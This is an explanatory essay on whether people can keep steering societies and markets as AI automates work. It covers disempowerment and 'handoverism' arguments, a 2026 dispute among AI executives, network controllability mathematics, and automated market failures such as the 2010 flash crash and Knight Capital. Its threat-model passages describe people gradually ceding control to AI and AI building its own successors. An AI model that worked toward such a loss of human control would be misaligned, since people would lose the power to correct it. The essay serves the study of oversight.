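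There are early signs of a backlash. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), 57 percent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community.

Resistance often fails, however. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking had mostly short-lived effects, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacks. Kulveit and colleagues did consider revolt, but thought automated security forces might contain it. Jedlička's critique is a good reason to doubt that people will lose influence smoothly and everywhere at once. It is much weaker evidence about who would win the conflicts, and he agrees that some may end in disempowerment.

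### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions will have a long time to respond. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI research from the development of useful products and from people's adoption of them. Organisations can adopt AI only as fast as they change their habits and rules. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Adoption is even slower in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous.

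Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do, monitoring them and limiting them, much as industrial workers went from manual labour to minding machines. Firms would pay for this work because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. That incentive weakens as AI becomes more reliable. If a human check costs more than the mistakes it prevents, a firm will want to drop it unless the law requires it.

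Adoption has also been very fast in some places. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said its AI model, Claude, wrote over 90 percent of the company's codebase in September. A software company can test new code within minutes, but a court needs much longer to test a new way of judging cases. The argument that adoption will be slow is therefore stronger for courts and hospitals than for the companies that build AI. Even where adoption is slow, people could still lose influence over forty years instead of five.

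### Delegating and surrendering

Kulveit and colleagues generally treat handing decisions to AI as a loss, but Davidson thinks refusing to hand them over could be a grave mistake. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could do better on every count and increase people's "effective control of the situation". If AI systems ran a country's hospitals and reliably brought deaths down to the level its parliament had chosen, the public would make fewer medical decisions but have more control over the death rate.

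This fits the definition of control by Chin and colleagues, which concerns outcomes rather than who does the work. But their definition also requires people to set the goals. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, criticises "handoverism", the view that humanity should entrust its future direction to AI. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would tell a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit" once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. If the AI did so perfectly, good things would happen whatever people chose afterwards, so people would not control them. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and how most of humanity would have consented to it.

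Delegating a task is therefore different from giving up the power to take it back. The table shows how that power shrinks as people delegate more.

| What AI does | What people still decide | How they could take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Drives taxis | Destinations and traffic law | Withdraw the operator's licence |
| Designs a cancer drug | Whether to approve and prescribe it | Withdraw approval |
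| Drafts laws for a legislature | Whether to pass them | Repeal them, if legislators still understand the law well enough |
| Builds the next generation of AI | When to start and stop | Stop, if they notice a problem in time |
| Arranges the world as it sees fit | Nothing after the first instruction | Ask, and hope that the AI agrees |

It also matters who holds the power to take a task back. Kulveit asks whom a government's AI systems would be loyal to. If they were loyal to the state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If they were loyal to the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. Loyal AI protects the public only if it is loyal to laws and procedures that the public can still change.

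### The dispute of November 2026

AI company leaders argued publicly about these questions in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also listed past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if that meant worse decisions.

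Executives at rival companies had been speaking out against such ideas without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." His colleague Dean Ball had argued in an October lecture that the industry silently agrees AI will come to run companies and governments. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball urged his audience to reject this consensus. He later adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which gives his own views rather than OpenAI's.

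An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control in public, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the phrase Altman had used earlier that month about a gradual handover. Amodei wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He had a "mixed" view of automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He thought companies might have to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit job losses, and might need limits on how autonomously AI builds its successors.

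*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans.

Amodei and Altman agree on the principle, but both face the difficulty that some tasks come close to governing. Amodei wants limits on AI that writes software from start to finish because it can write the next AI. Deciding whose contribution deserves a reward is a political question, even if an AI system answers it case by case. The Straits Times notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover.

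These executives sell AI and have commercial reasons to sound reassuring, so their statements are weak evidence of what their companies will do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that a handover to AI is unwanted but have no better plan. The only better alternative he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. A company that disagreed could publish which decisions its systems may never make alone, and let outsiders test whether people can take back the other decisions.

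### Control for a few

Even if Davidson is right about ownership and about leaders, most people could still lose control. He expects only a small fraction of people to own significant capital, and agrees that states may stop serving citizens whose labour they no longer need. Without anyone staging a coup, owners and officials could let competition run while everyone else lost influence. If 1 percent of the population came to own nearly everything, humans would still own the whole economy, but the other 99 percent would have very little power to steer it.

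Taxes on AI income or a compulsory investment for every citizen could spread that ownership, provided governments adopted them while they still depended on most people's work.

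## How many points of intervention does steering take?

No financial supervisor can direct every bank from day to day, but it may not need to, because banks influence one another. When one bank lends less, its borrowers have less to lend to others. Ashby's followers and the polycentrists disagree about how many members of such a network an overseer needs to reach. Engineers have a precise version of this question. They call a system controllable if suitable inputs can move it from any state to any other in finite time. A driver node is a member that must receive its own outside input for the whole network to be controllable. Since 2011, researchers have been able to count the driver nodes in very large networks, including networks of banks and firms.

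### A chain and a hub

The usual starting point is a linear model:

d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*

Here *x* lists the state of each of the *N* members, such as how far each bank's lending is above or below normal. The matrix *A* gives how strongly each member influences every other member. The overseer's inputs over time are *u*, and *B* shows which members receive them.

One input can control more than one quantity. A car's pedals change only its speed, but speed changes position, so on an empty straight road a motorist can reach any chosen point at any chosen speed. Rudolf Kalman's test, which Liu and Barabási (2016) explain in *Control principles of complex systems*, determines whether the same is true of any linear system. It sets these matrices side by side:

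*B*, *AB*, *A*²*B*, …, *A*ᴺ⁻¹*B*

The columns of *B* are the directions in which the inputs push the system immediately. The columns of *AB* are the directions the push takes after one step of influence, and so on. The system is controllable if these directions together span all *N* dimensions, that is, if the combined matrix has rank *N*.

Suppose banks 1 to 6 form a chain in which each bank influences the next with strength 1, and the overseer gives instructions only to bank 1. Then *B* = (1,0,0,0,0,0), *AB* = (0,1,0,0,0,0), *A*²*B* = (0,0,1,0,0,0), and each further step reaches one more bank. The six columns span six dimensions, so one driver is enough.

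Now suppose that bank 1 is a hub that influences the other five directly. *B* is the same as before, but *AB* = (0,1,1,1,1,1) and every later column is zero, so the rank is only 2. The overseer can move the hub and can move the five followers together, but it can't change the gap between any two followers. To control all six banks, it needs five drivers, with separate inputs to the hub and to four of the followers. It can then set the fifth follower through the hub.

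Real influences vary in strength, and nobody knows most of the strengths. Structural controllability, which C.-T. Lin introduced in 1974, avoids this problem because it requires knowing only which links exist. If one set of strengths makes a network controllable, almost every other set does too, because the exceptions require exact numerical coincidences.

That still leaves the problem of finding the drivers. Testing every possible set would mean 63 tests for six banks and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, found a shortcut. A matching is a set of links in which no two start at the same member and no two end at the same member. If *M* is the number of links in the largest possible matching, the number of driver nodes is

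*D* = max(1, *N* − *M*)

Roughly, each member can pass control to only one other, and any member that doesn't receive control this way needs an outside input. All five links in the chain can carry control, but only one can in the hub network, because all five start at the same bank.

| Network of six | Links | Largest matching | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Ring | 6 | 6 | 1 |
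| Hub influencing five others | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Five others influencing a hub | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The formula counts independent signals, and one signal can go to several members at once. A capital rule that applies equally to a thousand banks therefore counts as only one signal.

### What real networks need

Liu and colleagues applied the formula to 37 networks, and the shares varied enormously.

| Network | Members | Share that are drivers |
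|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast (larger of two maps) | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Ownership links among US corporations | 7,253 | 82.0% |
| Political blogs | 1,224 | 35.6% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Mobile phone users | 36,595 | 20.4% |
| Users of the technology site Slashdot | 82,168 | 4.5% |
| Staff of a consulting company | 46 | 4.3% |

The researchers had expected gene networks to need few drivers, because these networks exist to control a cell, and social networks to need many. They found largely the opposite. By this measure, full control of the ownership network would take separate inputs to nearly 6,000 corporations.

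To find out why, they shuffled the links while leaving each member with the same number of incoming and outgoing links. The share of drivers in the ownership network fell only from 82.0 to 81.5 percent. When they scattered the links completely at random, it fell to 48 percent. The number of links each member has usually matters much more than where those links lead, though Slashdot was an exception. Networks with few, unevenly spread links need the most drivers. In a well-connected random network, the share of drivers is about *e* to the power −*k*/2, where *k* is the average number of links per member. Among 10,000 firms, about 67 would be drivers if the firms averaged 10 links each, and about three if they averaged 16.

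Drivers also tend not to be hubs. A member needs its own input only if no incoming link is free to steer it, and a member with many incoming links usually has a free one. *Controlling networks*, a web page about research from Barabási's laboratory, reports that a member is less likely to be a driver the more incoming links it has, and that its outgoing links make no difference. A hub that influences everyone is still always a driver if nobody influences it, like bank 1 above, because it has no incoming links.

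This is a weak reason for supervisors to turn their attention from big banks to small ones. Four of the five drivers in the hub network are ordinary followers, listed because nothing else can move them separately, and an agency may not want to do that.

### Lending, payments and supply chains

The financial studies found the same pattern. Delpini, Battiston and colleagues (2013) report in *Evolution of controllability in interbank networks* that the drivers of an interbank market are often neither the best-connected banks nor the largest lenders. In Italy's electronic market, e-MID, only 10 to 25 percent of the top lenders were drivers in the early 2000s. The share rose quickly when the financial crisis began and lending fell, but stayed well below 100 percent.

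Delpini and colleagues also found that the share of banks that are drivers depends on the time resolution of the data, following a power law, and they conclude that policies have to suit the time scale. The share probably changes because a map of one day's loans has fewer links than a map of a month's, and sparser networks need more drivers. If so, a bank can be a driver on the daily map but not on the monthly one, and a supervisor has to decide which map describes the influence it wants to use.

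TARGET2, then the euro area's system for large payments, handled about 350,000 payments worth €2.3 trillion on an average day in the early 2010s. Banks in such a system pay one another with money they have just received, so one slow payer can delay many others. A 2013 study mapped which of its 691 participants were drivers of prompt payment, assuming that one bank influences another in proportion to the money that passes between them. Whether a bank was a driver had no evident correlation with how heavily other banks relied on it for cash. The researchers thought the theory behind the study was probably not ready for use in policy.

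The largest economic study, *Controllability Analyses on Firm Networks Based on Comprehensive Data* (Inoue, 2016), covers 1,109,549 Japanese firms and 5,106,081 links between suppliers and customers. Inoue looked for compulsory drivers, the firms that belong to every minimum set of drivers. If a government steers through demand, influence runs from customers to suppliers, and the compulsory drivers are firms with no business customers, such as many shops. If it steers through supply, they are firms with no recorded suppliers, which are common in farming, construction, information technology and health care. Compulsory drivers tend to be small in both cases, so a ministry that wanted full control would have to deal directly with many small firms.

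However, firms could name at most 24 suppliers and 24 customers, and they named those they considered important. Inoue points out that every firm buys stationery, but nobody counts it as a trade link. A firm whose suppliers all go unrecorded is classed as a compulsory driver, so the count partly reflects gaps in the data.

When Inoue kept only the firms with the most capital, in subsets as small as one in 32 firms, the share of compulsory drivers fell or hardly changed. Inoue attributes this to large firms having more links among themselves, and reports that the average rises from 6.0 links per firm in the full network to 9.2 in the smallest subset. But dividing the full network's total links by its total firms gives 9.2. The reported averages may therefore be in reverse order, in which case the explanation fails.

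A different difficulty with models of public policy is that full control can require inputs nobody is able to supply. Schoenenberger and Tanase (2017), in *Controlling complex policy problems*, analysed World Dynamics, Jay Forrester's 1971 model of population, capital, resources and pollution. They found that 34 of its 64 variables, or 53 percent, have to be drivers, meaning variables that need an outside input if the whole model is to be controlled. Any variable that nothing else in the model influences is automatically a driver. One of these is land area, which is also among the seven variables with the most control over the rest, but no government can steer the world's population by changing how much land there is.

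### Why one input might be enough

All these counts leave out what members do when nobody is influencing them. A bank that has lent too much, for example, tends to return to its normal level of lending. Cowan and colleagues challenged the counts for this omission in a 2012 paper, *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*. The model represents such a tendency as a link from a member to itself. If every member has one, each can be matched with itself and none is left over, so the formula gives one driver whatever the network's shape.

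For example, suppose the five followers in the hub network return to normal at different speeds. After a push from the hub, the slow ones are still affected after the fast ones have recovered, so an overseer can steer them separately by timing its pushes.

Liu and Barabási reply that this conclusion treats all the speeds as unrelated. If every member returns to normal at the same speed, the number of drivers is exactly what it would be if none did. When the strengths are known, a more precise test applies: the number of inputs needed equals the largest number of independent patterns that grow or fade at the same rate. For the hub network, the test gives these results:

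| How fast the five followers return to normal | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| All at the same speed | 5 |
| Three at one speed, two at another | 3 |
| All at different speeds | 1 |

The figure of 82 percent for US corporations would be badly wrong if each company adjusted at its own pace. Real firms are never exactly alike, which suggests that Cowan and colleagues are right about the mathematics and that one input would nearly always be enough.

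### What that one input would cost

Firms that differ only slightly are extremely hard to separate. Engineers measure this difficulty by control energy, the sum of the squared inputs over time. In a society, control energy represents the size of the interventions rather than physical energy.

Suppose one instruction reaches two banks equally, and deviations fade at 10 percent a day in the first bank and 11 percent in the second. Even with unlimited time, moving the banks one unit in opposite directions takes about 880 times as much control energy as moving both one unit in the same direction. If the rates are 10 and 20 percent, moving them in opposite directions takes 17 times as much.

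The energy needed to steer a network also rises steeply with its size. *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks* (Yan, Tsekenis et al., 2015) examines the energy needed to move a stable network of *N* nodes in the hardest direction. This energy grows like *e* to the power *N* with one driver, and like *e* to the power *N*/*D* with *D* drivers. The formula omits constants, so the figures below are useful only for comparison.

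| Drivers in a network of 100 | Energy for the hardest direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁴³ |
| 5 | about 500 million |
| 10 | about 22,000 |
| 20 | about 150 |
| 50 | about 7 |

Yan and colleagues tested real networks, including airline routes, emails and phone calls. When only one member received an outside input, the energy needed to steer the network varied by more than a hundred orders of magnitude depending on the direction. No direction required a prohibitive amount of energy when every member received its own input.

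In *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015) tested minimum sets of drivers in computer simulations, and the network often ended up nowhere near its target. They generated random networks of 100 members and varied the direction of the links. In the range where the theory requires the fewest drivers, the share of networks that were controllable in practice fell as low as about a tenth with four links per member, and almost to zero with six or eight. Denser networks need fewer drivers in theory, but in these simulations they were harder to control with that minimum.

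Each extra member in a chain multiplies the energy needed to steer it, and chains of more than seven members exceeded the numerical limit that Chen and colleagues used. They propose adding a few inputs at well-chosen points, which shortens the chains and greatly reduces the energy.

A central bank can't raise its interest rate to 500 percent one week and cut it to minus 300 percent the next, so practical limits rule out most of this theoretical control. Even a small change may require a long detour. A driver who wants to be a metre further back, but still moving forward at the same speed, has to stop, reverse and set off again. Liu and Barabási describe a proof that such detours are normal when there are fewer inputs than members. A government might therefore have to put the economy through a slump to change the pattern of lending slightly.

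Monitoring a network from a few points has the same weakness. Yan and colleagues show that the directions hardest to push are also the hardest to observe, and that uncertainty about them grows exponentially as the number of monitored members shrinks. A supervisor that collects good data from five banks out of a hundred may know the general level of lending well but not how it is distributed among the other 95.

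### Steering a few outcomes

Oversight bodies rarely want full control. A central bank, for example, wants low inflation and solvent banks, but it doesn't need the power to put every bank into any state it chooses.

In the hub network, full control takes five inputs, but one is enough to set the followers' average. Each follower moves with the hub, so their average does too, and the overseer can bring it to any value. This fails only if some followers react in the opposite direction and the effects cancel out. In general, an overseer has to span only as many dimensions as it has target quantities, however large the network is.

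An average can hide a dangerously weak bank, though. If four of five banks have capital worth 12 percent of their assets and the fifth has 2 percent, the average is a healthy 10 percent. Pushing the hub cannot close that gap, because it moves all five by the same amount. A supervisor who wants no bank to fail must either reach the weak bank directly or raise capital at all five until the weakest is safe, which would be expensive for the other four.

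Limited goals also avoid most of the energy problem. Yan and colleagues found that a network with *D* drivers can be moved with fairly little energy in about *D* directions. They note that cells and the body's control of movement also seem to need only a few directions. An agency with ten separate instruments can therefore hope to steer about ten broad patterns with a reasonable amount of energy, provided they are the ones it cares about.

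*Control of Dynamic Financial Networks* (Calafiore, Fracastoro and Proskurnikov, 2022) studies a limited goal of this kind. In its model, banks owe one another money over several periods, and one bank's failure to pay can cause others to default. A public authority has a fixed budget and can give cash to any bank at any time. A standard optimisation method finds the payments that best limit the losses. In the paper's numerical examples, small injections at a few banks greatly reduced the spread of defaults. If the authority knows the banks' future income and has its whole budget from the start, the best plan is to make all payments in the first period.

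The model makes the demanding assumption that the authority knows every debt between banks, but it doesn't require control over how any bank does business. *Reverse stress testing interbank networks* (2017) has an even more modest purpose. It borrows from control theory to find the smallest shocks to banks' balance sheets that could cause a given level of losses. A supervisor could use the answer to decide which banks need more capital, without steering the network. Some blunt instruments, such as a trading halt that stops everyone at once, don't require knowledge of the network's structure.

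### Automated markets and feeds

None of these studies covers markets full of AI agents, but some of those markets have similar network structures. If five banks use a lending model from the same supplier, the supplier is the hub. An oversight body that gets the supplier to tighten the model will reduce lending at all five banks. But it can't work through the supplier to restrain a reckless bank while helping a struggling one, unless the supplier makes separate versions of the model. Concentrated supply therefore makes it easier to steer average outcomes but harder to steer individual ones.

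A personalised feed works differently because the platform can show different things to different users. Liu and Barabási describe a model for such cases, in which the states belong to the links rather than to the members. The main drivers are members with more outgoing than incoming links. The hub network needs only one driver, the hub itself. In this model, drivers tend to be hubs and uneven networks are easier to control, the reverse of the earlier findings. So the number of drivers depends on whether a member can treat its neighbours differently, which a map of who is connected to whom does not show.

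A platform can send a different signal to each of its ten million users, while an agency that imposes one ranking rule on the platform sends the same signal to all of them. The agency can change what people see on average, such as the share of posts from unknown accounts, but it has far less ability than the platform to influence particular users. To protect particular users, an agency would need rules that account for their differences, such as stricter limits for children, or would have to give users their own controls.

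The linear model also describes a system well only near a steady state, and this limit matters more in automated systems. Markets in a panic are far from a steady state, and so is a social media feed when a rumour suddenly spreads. Liu and Barabási doubt that a general theory of control for nonlinear systems is feasible.

The links change too. A shopping agent could switch suppliers in seconds, so a list of drivers may be wrong a day later. Liu and colleagues found that most real networks have few or no links whose loss would increase the number of drivers, which is some reassurance. But different members can become drivers even if the number stays the same, and an agency that has spent a year building powers over one set of firms can't easily transfer them to another.

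Above all, firms notice when someone is steering them. The matrix *A* records how banks respond to one another in ordinary business. If a supervisor ordered one small lender to change its rates sharply to influence other banks, those banks would soon learn to ignore the lender or profit from its orders. The lender would then lose the influence that made it a useful driver. AI agents that learn from market data might find the pattern faster than people would.

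### Levers and institutions

The mathematics helps institutions most by showing when a particular demand is impossible. If a rule moves two firms by the same amount, no version of it can close the gap between them, so a legislature that wants the gap closed has to give its agency another instrument. The driver counts don't measure how many firms an agency has to supervise, because they are calculated on the assumption that it wants to be able to put every firm into any state. An agency may need to supervise only a handful of firms to meet broad goals, but nearly everyone to keep promises made to each individual.

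The figures on control energy offer polycentrists some support. In a network of 100, the hardest task is hopeless with one point of intervention but manageable with 20. But the calculation assumes that a single planner knows the whole network and chooses all 20 inputs together. Twenty authorities acting separately could work against one another and might need far more effort to reach the same result.

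The calculation also assumes that the planner sets the whole schedule of inputs in advance. Liu and Barabási note that engineers usually rely on feedback instead, because small disturbances push the system off its planned course. An oversight body also has to rely on feedback, and even well-placed instruments are of little use if it learns about a problem after the damage is done.

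## Can overseers see and act in time? Automated markets

Financial markets offer the best records of how oversight bodies cope with fast automated systems. Computers do much of the trading, exchanges log every order, and the worst failures have exact start and end times. The records also show that some parts of a response take much longer than others. An exchange can stop a fall in prices within seconds, while regulators need months to find out what caused it.

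### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two agencies investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that investors use to bet on, or protect themselves against, moves in the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was then worth about $50,000.

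FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the regulators' final report on the crash. Markets had been falling all day because investors feared Greece would default. By early afternoon, the orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion to about $2.65 billion. A mutual fund group then began selling 75,000 contracts to protect its shareholdings. It had once spread a similar sale over five hours, with people making some of the trades. This time it left the whole sale to a program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

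| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund group's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have built up, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders buy and resell over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Waiting buy orders are below 1% of their morning level, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading |
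| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices steady and begin to rise |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling, in a rising market |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its level before the drop |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade constantly and hold little at any moment. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it, from more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out the accounts that traded all day but kept their holdings close to where they started, and classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. About 15 of these were active on a normal day, and they accounted for 34 percent of all trading.

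Their large share of trading made the market look deeper than it was. In the 13 minutes before the pause, some long-term investors sold about 80,000 net contracts and others bought about 50,000, leaving about 30,000 for other traders to absorb. The high-frequency traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. Traders who bought futures while selling shares took most of the rest, which carried the fall into the stock market.

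The fund group's program made matters worse because it relied on heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. Its target was 9 percent of trading volume, so it was set to sell about 90 more contracts for every 1,000 that fast traders passed among themselves.

A supervisor watching the high-frequency traders for odd behaviour would probably have noticed nothing. Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings with changes in price, and found the same statistical relationship during the crash as on the previous days. In an earlier version of their study, they concluded that the high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made the price swings larger. The same behaviour had been harmless the day before, and did damage during the crash because a much larger seller had entered the market.

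### What a five-second pause could do

The Chicago exchange that runs the E-mini had written the rule for the pause in advance. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if the price falls to a set level. When there are few buyers, one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, and so on. The exchange's software checked whether the stop-loss orders about to trigger would move the price by more than six index points. If so, it stopped trades for five seconds but let traders add, change or cancel orders. It then restarted trading with an auction, as at the start of a normal day.

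The software could pause trading without identifying who was selling or why. When it did, the fund group's program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts, and it kept selling afterwards while prices rose. So the recovery didn't depend on finding and removing the source of the selling pressure. The agencies concluded that the pause had given traders time to reassess and programs time to reset. That is plausible, but one episode can't show that prices would have kept falling without the pause. They might have recovered anyway once they were low enough to attract buyers.

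The pause also covered only one product. In the stock market, many firms' programs had shut themselves down when prices moved too far, and their staff had to decide whether the data were wrong or something terrible had happened. Some firms stopped offering to buy. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only remaining offers were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening but let many others at bad prices stand.

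Uncoordinated pauses may have added to the damage. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices were moving too fast, and some people argued that this sent orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Others argued that the slowdown helped buyers return. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) records both arguments.

### Five months to explain half an hour

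The crash lasted 36 minutes, from the first sale to the recovery. The preliminary findings came out after 12 days and offered six working hypotheses. Staff had to piece together millions of trades in thousands of products. They wrote that trading took place in microseconds, but the process for collecting the data was "neither standardized nor fully automated". The agencies published their final report on 30 September 2010, 147 days after the crash.

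Even then the explanation was incomplete. The data firm Nanex disputed the main finding, arguing that the fund group had never placed orders to sell at whatever price was available. Researchers who later examined the orders found that half of them were of that kind. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, whom the agencies' report had not mentioned, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. They alleged that this had contributed to the crash. Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty the following year.

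Two weeks after the crash, while the investigation continued, the chair of the SEC announced that exchanges were preparing a first remedy, pauses in the trading of individual shares. These began on 10 June 2010 for companies in the S&P 500. If a share moved 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it stopped everywhere for five minutes. Like the E-mini pause, such a limit works whatever the cause, so the agencies' speed is little evidence of how well they understood the market.

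### Knight Capital

In late July 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in US shares, installed new software on the servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure that followed, which the firm's own records documented almost minute by minute.

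The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old program. Knight had stopped using that program in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005, it had moved the code that counted shares already bought and made the program stop. On the morning of 1 August, 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server and started the old program, which bought and sold without limit. In 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Closing these positions cost more than $460 million.

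Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic e-mails naming the error, beginning almost an hour and a half before the market opened. The messages weren't designed as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior employees could see a huge position building up in one account. But the monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, sounded no alert and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff then tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the old program to start running on those servers too.

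The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. At that morning's average pace, the position would have passed $2 million in about one second. A check that refused further orders at that point would have stopped the fault before anyone noticed it.

US law already required such checks. In November 2010, the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers to block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits before they reach an exchange. Knight had reviewed its controls and decided that it complied, and its chief executive had signed a defective certificate without noticing the mistake. In the review, Knight confirmed that existing controls worked as designed but did not consider what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in October 2013, as Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s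 massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported. This was more than 14 months after the loss, which had brought Knight to the edge of bankruptcy.

The case shows the risk of relying on rules that require automatic checks. A regulator can write such a rule years before an accident and still not know that a large firm has failed to connect the check to its machines. An examiner could have discovered this by asking Knight to send a deliberately excessive order through a copy of its system and watching whether anything stopped it.

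### Halts in practice

Later rules extended the same approach. Since 2013 US exchanges have used moving price bands for individual shares. They refuse trades outside the band, and pause trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds. They also lowered the thresholds for stopping the whole stock market. The old rules required a fall of 10 percent, so no halt was triggered on 6 May 2010. Under the new rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, stops for another 15 minutes at 13 percent, and ends for the day at 20 percent. The index fell more than 8 percent at its worst on 6 May, which would have triggered the first halt.

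Falling prices triggered the 7 percent halt on four days in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States. A halt can stop a cascade in which programs react to one another, but these falls had an obvious cause that no pause could remove, and prices kept falling for days.

Trading halts can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, the rules for individual securities produced 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and traders couldn't work out what a fund was worth while some of its shares were paused. Each rule was sensible alone, but the designers had not foreseen how hundreds of simultaneous pauses would interact. The exchanges later changed how trading resumes after a pause.

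Still, trading halts are the best way so far to meet the data-rate theorem's requirement for fast information about fast processes. An exchange with a preset limit only has to monitor the price, and the halt gives people time to make the harder decisions.

Halting trading works best where all trades pass through a few exchanges that can stop at the same time. Adrian (2026), writing for a European Central Bank forum, warns that halts and kill switches may be less effective in private or fragmented markets. Many bonds and currencies, for instance, trade directly between dealers, so no single exchange can halt that trading.

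### A record of every order

Regulators also tried to shorten the time they needed to understand a crash. In July 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that tracks every order for US shares and stock options from the customer's broker to the final trade. Investigators in 2010 had to request records from many firms, and the records came in different formats. With the audit trail they could search one set of records, which brokers submit by the next morning.

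Building the system took far longer than explaining the flash crash. The SEC did not approve a detailed plan until November 2016. Exchanges began reporting two years later, a year late, and replaced the company building the system a few months after that. Large brokers began reporting in 2020. The final stage, covering customer information, took effect only in 2024, 14 years after the crash had shown the need for the system.

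By then the debate had turned to cost and privacy. The audit trail's 2025 budget was about $249 million, according to an SEC order. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out its funding model, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The SEC approved a temporary replacement on 16 March 2026. Later that month it allowed the operators to keep data for less time and cut back functions that regulators rarely used, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026).

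The SEC had already approved an amendment in January that removes customers' names, addresses and dates of birth from the audit trail. The proposal estimated savings of $7 million to $9 million a year, about 3 percent of the budget, so privacy is the stronger argument for the amendment. A database of what every American investor buys is a tempting target for thieves and governments. But investigators who find a suspicious account must now ask a broker who owns it, which adds a step to the search that the audit trail was meant to speed up. In April 2026 the SEC opened a review of the whole system with its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Deloitte's *SEC Requests Feedback on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) notes that the SEC is asking, among other things, what the audit trail is for.

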